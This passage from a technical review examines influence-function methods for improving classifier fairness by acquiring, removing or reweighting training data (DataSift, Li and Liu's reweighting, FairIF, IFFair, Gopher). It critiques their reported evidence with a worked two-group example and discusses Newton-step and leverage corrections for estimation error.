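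Each additional record of the same kind has less effect. The first B positive moves the gap by 0.064, the fifth by 0.033 and the eighth by 0.023. A method that keeps choosing such records can use up its budget before it reaches the target, which may be why the ranking fell short on ACSEmployment. The other possible cause is the regression. If the errors mostly cancelled on that dataset, the predicted scores would contain little besides noise, and the top of the list would be close to a random sample.

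Rescoring helps with all of these problems except that the scores don't account for accuracy. In the two-group model, the original order is out of date after one addition, because the next positive in B then has an estimated effect of −0.058 and a negative in A has −0.060. If we rescore after each record, the method alternates between the two kinds and reaches a gap of exactly zero after six records, whereas the original order goes past zero with the eighth. For a logistic regression, rescoring takes less computation than the retraining that DataSift already does after every batch.

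### The earlier version without a search

Ekta and Pradhan (2024) tested a pure influence ranking, Inf-acq, in *Valuation-based Data Acquisition for Machine Learning Fairness*, the forerunner of DataSift. Inf-acq computes every training point's influence score for demographic parity, sorts the points once, and acquires them in that order. There is no separate pool. "Acquiring" a point means adding another one like it, which in effect gives extra weight to records already in the training data. This is an easier test than DataSift's because every label is known and no regression is needed to predict the scores.

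They trained logistic regressions on three datasets, and the results differ a lot:

| Dataset | Starting gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | −8% | about 0 after acquiring 4% |
| COMPAS | negative | 64% smaller after 15%, closed at about 35% |
| Adult | −18% | −4% after 5%, and no better than −2% after 35% |

The effect fades on the Adult curve, where the first 5% of the data removed 14 points of the gap and the next 30% removed only 2 more. The ranking fell short of closing the gap here, whereas in the DataSift experiments the influence ranking pushed the gap on Adult past zero. The two experiments share a dataset, a type of model and a kind of score, but one duplicated training points and the other added new records from a pool. A ranking that falls short on a dataset in one set-up may therefore overshoot on the same dataset in another.

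The method overshot on both COMPAS and German credit. On COMPAS, the top of the list consisted of people from the protected group with a favourable outcome. Beyond about 30%, the method began to select people from the privileged group, and the bias changed direction. This seems slightly inconsistent with the paper's statement that closing the gap takes 35%. On German credit, acquiring 35 or 38 points produced a bias of less than 1% towards the protected group.

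Ekta and Pradhan attribute the German result to records further down the list having a negative estimated impact. That can't be quite right, because a record with a negative impact would move the gap back towards where it started, not across zero. A simpler explanation is that the records were still "helpful" by the original scores and kept moving the gap in the same direction after it had closed, as in the two-group model.

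The paper's formula also has a sign problem. It defines a record's impact as the gap before acquisition minus the gap after, and selects the records with the highest impact first. All three gaps start negative, so the rule as written would choose the records that make them more negative. The reported gaps move towards zero, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign or the absolute gap.

Inf-acq beat the two methods that Ekta and Pradhan compared it with. Random selection showed no steady improvement. DeepDiver, which finds combinations of features with too few records and adds more, improved fairness on German credit but made it worse in some settings on the other two datasets. On Adult, it acquired 10,803 records to bring every group it identified up to 20,000, and the bias increased. These comparisons are good evidence that choosing data by the scores tends to improve fairness, since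 no retraining step filters out bad choices here. They are weaker evidence that the scores rank individual records correctly. Most of the benefit could come from identifying that the protected group needs more positive examples, which a much simpler rule could also do.

Comparing the scores with exact retraining would help to settle this, and Ekta and Pradhan were close to having one. They timed exact retraining on all three datasets:

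| Dataset | Exact retraining | Computing the Hessian for Inf-acq |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 21.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| COMPAS | 567.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Adult | 6,915 seconds | 132.2 seconds |

The paper describes the saving as orders of magnitude, though it is about 6-fold on German credit and 52-fold on Adult. More importantly, the paper never compares the ranking from the scores with the exact ranking from retraining, which took less than half a minute to compute on German credit.

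### What retraining after each batch hides

DataSift's good results can't show that the scores are accurate, because the search would make progress even with bad scores. Suppose the scores are useless, and each batch is equally likely to narrow or widen the fairness gap by 0.01. Adding ten batches without checking them would, on average, leave the gap unchanged. If the method retrains after each batch and keeps only the ones that help, it will keep about five of the ten and narrow the gap by about 0.05. The bandit rule improves on this by returning to partitions where batches have helped before.

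AutoData is a real example of such a method. It improved models without scoring individual records, and the simpler variant of DataSift also draws its batches at random within a partition. A fair test of the scores would therefore compare DataSift using top-ranked batches with DataSift using random batches from the same partitions, counting rejected batches as well as accepted ones. If the scores are good, DataSift should reject far fewer batches when it uses the top-ranked ones. A comparison with random selection from the whole pool would not separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the search.

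Retraining 20 or 40 times takes little compute for a logistic regression, and a buyer who only wants a fairer model has no reason to care which step of DataSift made it fairer. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to use the ranking without retraining, for instance because the model is too large. The relevant evidence for them is the influence-only results, which are mixed.

### Models outside the method's assumptions

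Like Koh and Liang's derivation, DataSift's assumes a strictly convex loss. Hasan and Pradhan list support vector machines and neural networks among the models that meet this assumption, but neural networks don't. Swapping two neurons that differ in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the network's parameters but not the function it computes or its loss. If a network's best set of parameters has two such neurons, swapping them gives a second minimum, so the training objective can't be strictly convex, because a strictly convex function has at most one minimum.

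Support vector machines are a less serious case. A linear one with the usual penalty on large coefficients has an objective that is strictly convex in those coefficients, and the only problem is the kink in its hinge loss. Ekta and Pradhan were more careful about this in the earlier paper, where they restricted their experiments to logistic regression and described influence functions as applicable to "a niche class of machine learning models".

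DataSift can still run on a neural network, because the search only needs a model it can retrain and evaluate. But a good result with a neural network would be even weaker evidence for the influence scores than one with logistic regression, because neural networks violate the assumptions behind the influence formula.

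## Removing and reweighting existing training points with the same score

Influence scores also work on the data a team already has, which helps when there is no candidate pool to buy from. Removing a point lowers its weight by as much as adding one raises it, so the estimated effect of removing training point $z_i$ on the fairness gap is the addition score with its sign reversed:

$$r_i = +\frac{1}{n}\,s\cdot\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

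The best points to remove are those whose duplicates would do the most harm.

### Fractional weights

A point can also lose part of its weight. If we multiply the weight of each $z_i$ by $1-w_i$, the estimated change in the gap is $\sum_i w_i r_i$. Setting $w_i = 0$ leaves the point unchanged, $w_i = 0.5$ halves its weight, $w_i = 1$ removes it, and $w_i = -1$ counts it twice.

In the two-group model, with six positives out of ten in A and three out of ten in B, removing one point has these effects on the gap of 0.30:

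| Removed point | Estimated change in gap | Exact change in gap |
|---|---|---|
| A positive | −0.04 | −0.044 |
| B negative | −0.03 | −0.033 |
| A negative | +0.06 | +0.067 |
| B positive | +0.07 | +0.078 |

Every estimate for removing a point is 10% too small, whereas the estimates for adding points were 10% too large. Removing someone from a group of ten leaves nine, so each remaining person has more weight than in the estimate.

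The best removal, a positive from A, narrows the gap by 0.044, compared with 0.064 for the best addition, a positive in B. The removal has less effect because positives are the majority in A and the model fits them fairly well, whereas they are rare in B.

Every training point already has a label, so when we consider removing one, the sign of its score doesn't depend on a guessed label. But removal can only lose information. In the two-group model, dropping four positives from A and one negative from B closes the gap exactly, with both groups at one third. These removals add no information about B, and they leave the model's rate for A far below the 0.6 in the original data.

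### Editing the model instead of refitting it

*Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* estimates the effect of dropping points and never retrains. It scores every training point on the validation gap, lists the points that widen it, and adds the estimated effects of removing them to the parameters:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{edited}} = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{dropped}} H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta).$$

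The paper's formula omits the factor $1/n$, but the method also tunes the scale of the Hessian on validation data, which can make up for the omission.

The paper proves that dropping every harmful point minimises the linearised gap. In the two-group model, this rule would drop all six positives from A and all seven negatives from B. The estimates add up to −0.45, so the predicted gap is −0.15. Refitting gives a gap of −1, because everyone left in A is negative and everyone left in B is positive. In practice, the method drops the most harmful points first and stops when the validation gap stops shrinking, which the paper found works better than dropping every harmful point.

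An edited model can differ a lot from a retrained one. If we drop four positives from A, the formula lowers A's probability to 0.44, while refitting lowers it to 0.33. The reported gaps are still valid, because they were measured by running the edited model on test data. They are evidence that the edit moves the parameters in a useful direction, but they don't show what retraining without those points would do.

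With small neural networks on tabular data, cancelling the estimated influence of the 500 most harmful points cut the demographic parity gap from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult and from 0.22 to 0.01 on a dataset about public health insurance in California.

The paper also tested classifiers that detect toxic online comments, comparing comments annotated as concerning Muslims with all others. With a linear classifier on top of BERT, a pretrained language model, editing reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.246 to 0.011, while a fairness penalty during training reduced it only to 0.185. The two methods scored similarly on equalized odds, at 0.125 and 0.133. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, was between 57% and 59% throughout, compared with 50% for guessing. Because these classifiers have little accuracy to lose, the experiment is a poor test of how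 much improving fairness reduces accuracy.

In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) removed up to 5% of the training points from four datasets, starting with the points scored as most harmful to fairness, and trained logistic regressions on the rest. This reduced the demographic parity gap, while removing the same number of points at random did not. When they removed points by their influence on accuracy instead, accuracy improved substantially on only one dataset.

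### Closing the gap at no estimated cost

None of these removal rules limits the damage to accuracy. Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, add such a limit. Let $r_i$ be the estimated effect of removing point $i$ on the absolute smooth gap $|F|$, and $u_i$ its estimated effect on the validation loss. Their method chooses weights by solving a linear program:

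$$\min_{w}\;\sum_i w_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i r_i = -|F|,\qquad \sum_i w_i u_i \le 0,\qquad 0\le w_i\le 1.$$

The solution closes the whole estimated gap without raising the estimated validation loss, while removing as little weight as possible. If no weights meet all the constraints, a second program finds the weights that give the largest estimated reduction in the gap, with the same limit on loss and a cap on the total weight removed. The method then retrains the model with the new weights. Li (2023), in a summary with the same title, reports that solving the program takes a few seconds for more than 30,000 training points.

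The "no utility cost" in the title rests on a theorem with three main conditions:

- The gap is not already at a local minimum.
- The gradients of the training points span the whole parameter space, so reweighting can push the parameters in any direction.
- The gradients of the gap and of the validation loss are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other.

If the two gradients are independent, some direction lowers the gap without raising the loss. Reweighting can move the parameters in that direction, but some $w_i$ may be negative. The training gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so adding the same constant to every $w_i$ doesn't change the estimated shift in the parameters. A large enough constant makes every $w_i$ non-negative, and dividing by the largest brings them to at most 1.

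These conditions are easy to meet, because two gradients with 100 entries each are almost never exact multiples of each other. But the theorem guarantees only that some estimated improvement exists, however small. It doesn't guarantee that the weights can close the gap, or that the actual loss will stay the same after retraining.

The two-group model shows how the actual effect of removing points can differ from the estimate. When the validation set has the same rates as the training set, the gradient of the validation loss is zero. This breaks the third condition, but the program still runs, and the limit on loss has no effect. The fewest removals that reduce the gap by an estimated 0.30 are all six positives from A, which contribute 0.24, and two negatives from B, which contribute 0.06. Refitting then gives A a probability of zero and B a probability of 0.375, so the gap is −0.375.

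Li and Liu added two settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, because the estimates become less accurate as more weight changes. The program then has to close only a fraction $1-\beta$ of the estimated gap, but it must also achieve at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the largest estimated fall in validation loss. With $\beta = 0.43$ in the two-group model, the program removes about 4.3 points' worth of weight from A's positives, and refitting closes the gap almost exactly. But A's rate falls to 0.30, and the average validation loss rises from 0.64 to 0.74, although the estimated rise is still zero. With a cutoff of 0.5, accuracy falls from 65% to 55%.

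The settings Li and Liu chose show how much correction the estimates needed. For demographic parity on Adult with logistic regression, they searched on the validation set and chose $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. The program therefore aimed to close only a fifth of the estimated gap and required 30% of the best available estimated improvement in loss. Each pair of settings in the search requires solving the program and retraining again, although they call the method one-pass.

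They tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, German credit and a dataset on crime in US communities. For neural networks, they computed influence on the last layer only and retrained only that layer, which keeps the problem convex. In most cases, fairness improved and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. In a few, fairness improved a lot but accuracy fell a little. They note that when base rates differ, demographic parity can't in general be achieved without losing accuracy.

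Li and Liu also checked the scores against retraining by removing 500 randomly chosen Adult records one at a time. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in both validation loss and a smooth equal opportunity gap. Koh and Liang had tested only the most influential points, so a random sample is a harder test. For groups of 250 records, the correlation stayed high but the errors grew, which is also a concern for Gopher because it removes whole subgroups.

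Li and Liu also tested flipping labels instead of reducing weights, which could change the fairness loss more. In the two-group model, for example, turning one of A's positives into a negative both removes a positive and adds a negative, so the gap falls by 0.10 instead of 0.044. But they prefer reweighting because training on falsified data could be legally questionable.

### Reweighting when training groups are unknown

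Wang, Wu and He (2022), in *FairIF*, published at a conference in 2024, addressed the case in which only a small validation set has group labels. Each training point gets the weight $1/n + \epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ can be positive or negative. The method chooses the changes by minimising

$$\Big(G_1 + \sum_i \epsilon_i a_i\Big)^2 + \Big(G_2 + \sum_i \epsilon_i b_i\Big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\epsilon\rVert.$$

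Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the smooth gaps between the groups in true positive rate and true negative rate, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are point $i$'s influence scores for those gaps. The squared terms penalise overcorrecting a gap as well as undercorrecting it, and the last term keeps the changes small. The method then retrains the same architecture on the reweighted data.

FairIF and Li and Liu's program both use group labels only from the validation set, because both measure the gap on a fixed validation set, although Wang, Wu and He present this as distinctive to FairIF. The more important differences are that FairIF can raise weights as well as lower them and doesn't need a linear programming solver.

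They justify the two targets by claiming that equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates also make accuracy equal across groups. This isn't true in general. Suppose both groups have a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.6, but their base rates are 51% and 39%. Their accuracies are then 75.3% and 71.7%.

They also give a bound on the test gap, but it is too loose to be useful for validation sets of ordinary size. With 1,000 people and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone is 0.13.

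The experimental results support the method better. On FairFace, a dataset of face photographs, the average of the gaps in true positive and true negative rates fell from 0.072 to 0.005, while accuracy stayed at about 86.6%. On CelebA, the same measure fell from 0.249 to 0.122, with almost no change in accuracy. The method tended to increase the training weight of photographs of blond men, who are rare in CelebA, and reduce that of photographs of blond women, so part of the benefit may come from rebalancing groups.

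### What later comparisons found

In other researchers' tests, Li and Liu's method usually reduced accuracy somewhat. When Wang, Wu and He ran it with logistic regression, accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point on Adult, 3.5 on German credit and 0.8 on COMPAS. With FairIF, it fell by 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 points on the same datasets. However, their original model was only 69.8% accurate on Adult, where predicting a low income for everyone gives about 75% on the full data. Unless they rebalanced the dataset, that baseline is too weak to support much of a conclusion.

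*IFFair*, from December 2025, scores each point by comparing its effects on the two groups' losses, and turns these scores into weights in one of two ways. The uniform version selects points whose removal should lower the unprivileged group's loss and raise the privileged group's, and gives them all the same reduced weight. The diverse version gives each harmful point its own weight by solving a linear program much like Li and Liu's. Its fairness constraint requires a chosen share of the largest possible reduction in the difference between the groups' influences, so it doesn't aim directly at closing a fairness gap. Both versions retrain the model.

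Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured gaps in positive predictions (demographic parity), false positive rates, equalized odds and error rates. With logistic regression, the uniform version more than halved the gap in 17 of the 28 combinations of dataset and gap, and the diverse version did so in 19. The diverse version's average reduction ranged from 54% for demographic parity to 82% for false positive rates. Its accuracy fell by at most about one point, and on one dataset it rose by nearly seven.

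The gains were smaller with neural networks, where IFFair computes influence on the last layer only. All 28 gaps still shrank in absolute size, but only 10 shrank by more than half. On Adult, for example, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.193 to 0.173. A much simpler method, which weights each combination of group and label inversely to its frequency, gave a smaller gap than IFFair in 11 of the 28 cases. However, it lowered accuracy on six of the seven datasets, by 3 to 14 points.

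IFFair also did not consistently beat Li and Liu's older method on neural networks. Each cell below gives accuracy, the demographic parity gap and the gap in false positive rates:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 84.2%, 0.193, 0.113 | 62.0%, 0.160, 0.080 |
| Li and Liu, for demographic parity | 84.2%, 0.168, 0.056 | 61.0%, 0.103, 0.053 |
| Li and Liu, for false positive rates | 84.0%, 0.160, 0.021 | 61.2%, 0.111, 0.044 |
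| IFFair, diverse version | 84.1%, 0.173, 0.067 | 61.7%, 0.084, 0.027 |

Li and Liu's method did better on Adult, and IFFair did better on COMPAS. With logistic regression, Li and Liu's weights for demographic parity lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.5 points on all four datasets that Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried. Their weights for false positive rates lowered it by at most 0.3 points. This fits Li and Liu's warning about demographic parity, and suggests that the claim in their title is roughly right for some gaps and too strong for others.

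Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same while errors shift from one group to another. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of different sizes and base rates and found that reweighting could reduce underestimation in one group while introducing it in another. The pattern held across six classifiers, from logistic regression to neural networks, and overall accuracy barely changed. The study concerns reweighting in general, but Li and Liu's program has the same weakness because it limits only the total validation loss. Replacing that limit with a separate one for each group would require only one more solve for $s$ and would rule out weights estimated to harm either group.

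### Training that already includes a fairness penalty

All the methods so far start from a model trained for accuracy alone. Wang, Wang and Liu studied models trained with a penalty on unfairness, where a training point can affect the model through both its loss and the penalty. They approximate removal by undoing one step of gradient descent, with no inverse Hessian. For demographic parity, the penalty's part of training point $i$'s influence on the model's output $f$ for person $j$ is

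$$\lambda\,\frac{\eta}{n}\,\alpha_i\;\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\alpha_i$ is +1 for the favoured group and −1 for the other. This term depends on the point's group and not on its label, the reverse of scores computed without a penalty.

One unusual pruning method combines each point's influences on the whole training set into one score, then removes the points with the smallest absolute scores first. Because this rule ignores the sign, it treats a point that widens the fairness gap the same as one that narrows it by the same amount. The rule is supported by a one-dimensional example in which low-scoring points lie near the decision boundary and removing them shifts the boundary in a helpful direction, but this is weak evidence that it would work on other data.

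On Adult, keeping 20% to 40% of the data gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. With less than 10% left, the fairness gap was large again. On CelebA, the gap kept shrinking as more data was removed, but accuracy dropped sharply once less than about 20% remained. A small gap at that point isn't much of an achievement, because a model that has learned little may treat the groups alike simply by making similar predictions for everyone.

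Wang, Wang and Liu also checked the approximation on 1,000 random pairs of training and test points from Adult. For each pair, they updated a small neural network on the training point and compared the change in its output on the test point with the estimated change. The correlation was close to 1. But like Pang and colleagues' check of Fair Influential Sampling, this comparison covers only a single parameter update, so the estimates may still be poor predictions of the effect of retraining.

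## Errors in convex models: large steps, batches and many parameters

A single small update is the easiest case for a linear estimate. The effect of retraining after adding or removing many records is harder to estimate, and the estimate can be badly wrong even if the loss is convex, training has converged and the Hessian is positive definite. The two-group model meets all three conditions.

Each group has 10 training points, and the model fits B's rate of positives, 0.3. Adding one B positive raises that rate by an estimated 0.07, so adding ten should raise it by 0.70, to 1.00. But B would then have 13 positives among 20 members, so the rate actually rises by 0.35, to 0.65. An eleventh B positive would take the predicted rate above 1, which is impossible. For removing B negatives, the estimate is too small. Each removal raises the rate by an estimated 0.03, so removing five should raise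 it by 0.15, but it leaves three positives among five members, a rise of 0.30.

### Why additions come out too large and removals too small

Suppose a group has $N$ members and a rate of positives $p$, and we add or remove $k$ points with label $y$. The changes in the rate are

| | Estimated change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding $k$ points | $k(y-p)/N$ | $k(y-p)/(N+k)$ |
| Removing $k$ points | $-k(y-p)/N$ | $-k(y-p)/(N-k)$ |

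The estimate divides by the original group size even when the group grows or shrinks. It is therefore twice the true effect when the group doubles, and half the true effect when the group halves.

The same thing happens in other convex models because every training point adds curvature to the summed loss. Adding points makes the minimum harder to move, so each further gradient shifts the parameters less, while removing points has the opposite effect. The first-order estimate uses the starting Hessian throughout, so it misses this change. Koh and colleagues, whose experiments covered removals, likewise say that influence functions tend to overestimate the effect of adding a group.

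Exact values for single records wouldn't solve the problem either. Adding one B positive raises B's rate by exactly 0.064, and ten times that is 0.64, nearly double the true increase of 0.35 from adding ten. The sum leaves out the interaction between records, which is strong when they affect the same parameters. A B positive and an A negative affect different parameters, so their joint effect on the gap is exactly the sum of their separate effects.

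Ignoring interactions can lead us to choose the wrong batch. Suppose we can add four records to narrow the gap of 0.30. The scores of four B positives sum to −0.28, while those of two B positives and two A negatives sum to −0.26, so we would choose the first batch based on the scores. After refitting, however, the gap is 0.100 with the first batch and 0.083 with the mixed one.

### The Newton-step correction

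A Newton step uses the Hessian of the changed dataset. When a set $T$ joins the training data, the estimated shift is

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{Newton}} = -\Big(nH + \sum_{z\in T}\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{z\in T}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

For removal, both sums change sign. The influence estimate is the same formula without the sum inside the inverse.

In linear and logistic regression, a single point changes the Hessian only along its own feature vector $x$. A standard identity for such changes, the Sherman–Morrison formula, then reduces the correction to one division:

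$$\text{adding: } \frac{\text{score}}{1+h}, \qquad \text{removing: } \frac{\text{score}}{1-h}, \qquad h = \frac{1}{n}\,q(1-q)\,x^\top H^{-1}x.$$

Here "score" is the first-order estimate of the effect, and $h$ is the point's leverage, the share of the training data's total curvature that the point contributes in the direction it pushes the parameters. Squared-error regression has no factor $q(1-q)$.

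Every point in the two-group model has a leverage of $h = 0.1$, which accounts for the 10% errors in the single-point estimates. With $k$ identical points, the divisor becomes $1+kh$ for additions and $1-kh$ for removals. This gives the correct values of 0.70/2 = 0.35 for the ten additions and 0.15/0.5 = 0.30 for the five removals. Koh and colleagues prove the removal formula for repeated copies of a point.

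The perfect match is partly luck. For the ten additions, the Newton step moves B's parameter by 1.67, while refitting moves it by only 1.47. The error in the linear approximation of the rate happens to cancel this overshoot. A Newton step gives the exact parameters only when the loss is quadratic, as in least-squares regression.

The correction can also change the ranking of individual candidates. Leverage can't exceed 1 for a training point, but it can for a candidate outside the training set. If a candidate's features double and its predicted probability stays the same, its score doubles in size and its leverage quadruples. Unusual records therefore tend to get the largest scores and the largest overestimates. A candidate with a score of −0.020 and a leverage of 1.5 has a corrected effect of −0.008, which puts it behind one with a score of −0.010 and a leverage of 0.05.

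Computing leverage requires $H^{-1}x$ for each candidate, so one linear solve is no longer enough for the whole pool. For a logistic regression with 100 parameters, this takes only about 10,000 operations per candidate once the Hessian is factorised. For 10,000 candidates, the total is 100 million operations, about a sixth of the computation needed to train the model once on 30,000 records. Correcting the estimate for a whole batch is harder, because each possible batch has its own Hessian and its effect is no longer the sum of its candidates' individual effects.

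### When there are as many parameters as records

In an unpenalised logistic regression with $d$ parameters, the leverages of the $n$ training points add up to $d$, so the average is $d/n$. With 100 parameters and 30,000 records, the average is about 0.003 and hardly matters for a single point. As $d$ approaches $n$, the average approaches 1 and the removal factor $1/(1-h)$ becomes very large. A penalty on large parameters lowers the leverages, which limits the error.

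Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct each point by its own leverage and then add up the results:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in T}\frac{H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)}{1-h_i}.$$

This estimate is the sum of the Newton steps for removing each point alone. The effects still add up, so sorting points by their effects gives the best set under the estimate.

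The experiments tested the method with logistic regressions on images, emails and audio clips. Each experiment removed sets of 0.1% to 5% of the training points, some chosen at random and others for similar features or high influence. After each removal, the model was retrained to measure predicted probabilities, test loss, and loss on the full training set. The ratio $d/n$, an upper bound on average leverage, ranged from 0.21 for separating cats from dogs to 1.14 for separating dogs from fish.

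The plain estimates usually understated the effects of retraining, while the rescaled estimates were close to both those effects and the Newton steps. The paper shows this in plots but does not give a summary figure for the improvement. The rescaled estimates were less accurate on the audio data and on some subsamples of a film-review dataset. On the film-review data, the two methods agreed when there were far more records than parameters, and the plain estimates became less accurate as the number of records fell. Strong regularisation also made the two methods' estimates more similar.

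These results help explain why a ranking can be right even when the estimated effects are far from their true sizes. If most points have similar leverage, the correction multiplies all the scores by about the same factor, which largely preserves their order. On the cat-and-dog task the factor varied, and the plain estimates put the removed sets in the wrong order. Rubinstein and Hopkins attribute this to the sets having been chosen in different ways, which changed how the estimated effects related to the actual ones.

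Rescaling each point doesn't account for interactions between points. In the two-group model, the rescaled sum for removing five B negatives is 0.17, only slightly closer to the true value of 0.30 than the 0.15 obtained without rescaling. The paper's guarantee assumes that different records move the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, which is false for members of the same group. In this model, the guarantee covers at most four removals.

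The guarantee is much more useful when the features are random and there are many of them. For linear regression with such features, it covers removals of up to about $n/\sqrt d$ points, whereas an earlier bound for plain influence covers about $n/d^2$. With 10,000 points and 100 parameters, the limits are 1,000 points and one point, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### How the errors grow

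Rubinstein and Hopkins later worked out how the errors depend on the number of points removed, $k$, as well as on $n$ and $d$. They analysed logistic regression with independent, normally distributed features, where $k$ and $d$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Up to logarithmic factors, the distances between the parameter estimates scale as follows:

| Distance | Random removals | Worst-case removals |
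|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
| Influence estimate to Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

The Newton step is much more accurate than the influence function when the parameters far outnumber the removed points. With 100 parameters and one removed point, the influence function's error is about ten times the Newton step's, ignoring constant factors.

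Removing $k$ random points typically moves the parameters by about $\sqrt{kd}/n$, so the relative error of the influence estimate is about $(k+d)/n$. The error is therefore small only when the batch size $k$ and the number of parameters $d$ are both small compared with the dataset size $n$.

Batches chosen by score are closer to the worst case, because their members push in a common direction. If such a batch is also much larger than the number of parameters, the entries in both rows of the table grow as $k^2/n^2$. The theory then no longer shows that a Newton step is more accurate than the influence estimate.

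Earlier bounds couldn't explain the difference between the methods. They required a minimum curvature at all parameter values, but the curvature of logistic loss shrinks as the parameters grow. Adding a penalty guarantees that minimum, but at typical penalty sizes the bounds grow with more data even though the real errors shrink. The new analysis needs enough curvature only near the Newton step.

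It also suggests a second correction for large random removals, multiplying the rescaled sum by $n/(n-k)$. Removing a random half of the data roughly halves the Hessian of the summed loss, so the same total gradient moves the parameters about twice as far. In tests on synthetic data and film reviews, this correction and the Newton step were substantially more accurate than the plain and singly rescaled estimates. The analysis covers removals, but the same reasoning gives a factor of $n/(n+k)$ for adding random records from the same population.

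That factor doesn't fully correct the estimate when the removed points all come from one group. For the five B negatives, $n/(n-k)$ is 20/15, which raises the estimate from 0.17 to 0.22. The true effect is 0.30, because the removal takes half of group B but only a quarter of the dataset.

### Wrong sizes, often in the right order

Koh and colleagues tried to make influence estimates fail by removing large sets of similar points. For most of their datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training points. The points in some groups shared a feature value, a cluster or a class, while those in others had high influence on the same test point. Every rank correlation between the estimated effects and the effects measured by retraining was at least 0.89.

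The estimates tended to be too small, except for groups whose removal should lower the loss on a test point. For those groups, the curvature of that loss also matters. A Newton step predicted most effects closely but was less accurate on a dataset of hospital patients. The outdated Hessian was therefore the main source of error in most of these tests.

The ranking was sometimes less reliable for naturally occurring groups. When Koh and colleagues grouped a language dataset by the crowdworker who wrote each example, the rank correlations for test loss were 0.77 to 0.86. Stronger regularisation generally improved the ranking in their experiments.

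They also built examples in which the influence estimates rank groups in the wrong order. In one, they used 120 points with 60 features and chose pairs of points for which the Newton step and the influence estimate pointed in very different directions. They could then find a test point for which the two predictions had opposite signs. In another example, removing copies of one point changed the Hessian much more than removing copies of a second point, so a group with a small estimate could have a large effect.

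The two-group model shows the second kind of failure. The estimated effect on the gap is −0.20 for removing five positives from group A and −0.18 for removing six negatives from group B. Refitting gives −0.40 and −0.45, which reverses their ranking. The actual effect is 2 times the estimate for group A, which lost half of its members, and 2.5 times the estimate for group B, which lost 60%.

### Gopher's comparison on fairness gaps

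Koh and colleagues measured predictions and losses. When Pradhan and colleagues built Gopher, a system for tracing bias to groups of records, they compared estimates with the results of retraining for demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity.

Gopher starts with single conditions, such as "aged 45 or over", and keeps those that cover enough of the training data, at least 5% in the main experiments. It merges them into longer descriptions and keeps a merged one only if its estimated effect is larger than that of either part. It then ranks groups by bias reduction relative to their size and skips groups that overlap too much with those already chosen.

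The researchers compared three ways to estimate a group's effect:

- The first-order estimate adds up influence scores.
- The second-order estimate, based on a formula by Basu, You and Feizi, also accounts for the group's own Hessian.
- The one-step estimate takes a single step of gradient descent on the data without the group.

The paper tests the first-order, second-order and one-step estimates on the German credit dataset, using logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network. The second-order estimate was generally closest to the results of retraining, especially when the parameters changed little. The first-order estimate was less accurate because it ignores interactions, and the one-step estimate was less accurate because it stops before the model converges. Both did worst on large groups of training points. These results contradict an earlier claim in the paper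 that the one-step estimate is more accurate than the second-order one.

A second-order expansion can still fail on a large step. In the two-group model, the first-order estimate replaces $1/(1-kh)$ with 1, and a plain second-order expansion replaces it with $1+kh$. When five B negatives are removed, this improves the estimate from 0.15 to 0.225. When ten B positives are added, the corresponding factor is $1-kh=0$, so the predicted effect is zero. Including the next term in the series would bring the prediction back to 0.70.

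For removals of up to 10% of German credit, influence functions were up to 10,000 times faster than retraining. The one-step method took almost as long as retraining, partly because retraining started from the original parameters. Influence functions also require a long computation up front. With a neural network on Adult, precomputing the gradients and the Hessian took about 1,800 seconds, and finding the top three groups took another 56. Retraining without one group took just over 10 seconds, so Gopher saves time only if it evaluates more than about 185 groups. On German credit, Gopher evaluated 13,625 descriptions with four conditions in under 20 seconds.

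On German credit, the best group to remove was women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the training data. Retraining without them reduced the demographic parity gap between age groups by 55%. On Adult, where the model was a neural network, the second-order estimates greatly understated the true effects, and removing the best group reduced the gap by only 12%. These reductions may be optimistic, because the researchers had no separate validation data and used the gap on the test data in the search.

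It is unclear how much the second-order estimate improved the choice of groups. As a baseline, Pradhan and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the first-order scores. On German credit, the tree depended on which software library had fitted the model. Its top two groups were consistent with Gopher's with one library, but with the other its best group reduced the gap by 33%, compared with 55% for Gopher's. On data about New York police stops, the tree's top group was smaller than Gopher's and reduced the gap slightly more, by 27% compared with 26%. The two searches also form groups differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the estimates. In their accuracy tests, Pradhan and colleagues measured errors in size and didn't report rank correlations.

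### Giving each part of a group its own weight

Parts of a group can need different corrections. If we remove five B negatives and one A positive, the estimate for the B negatives needs to double, while the estimate for the A positive needs to grow by only 11%, so no single factor corrects both.

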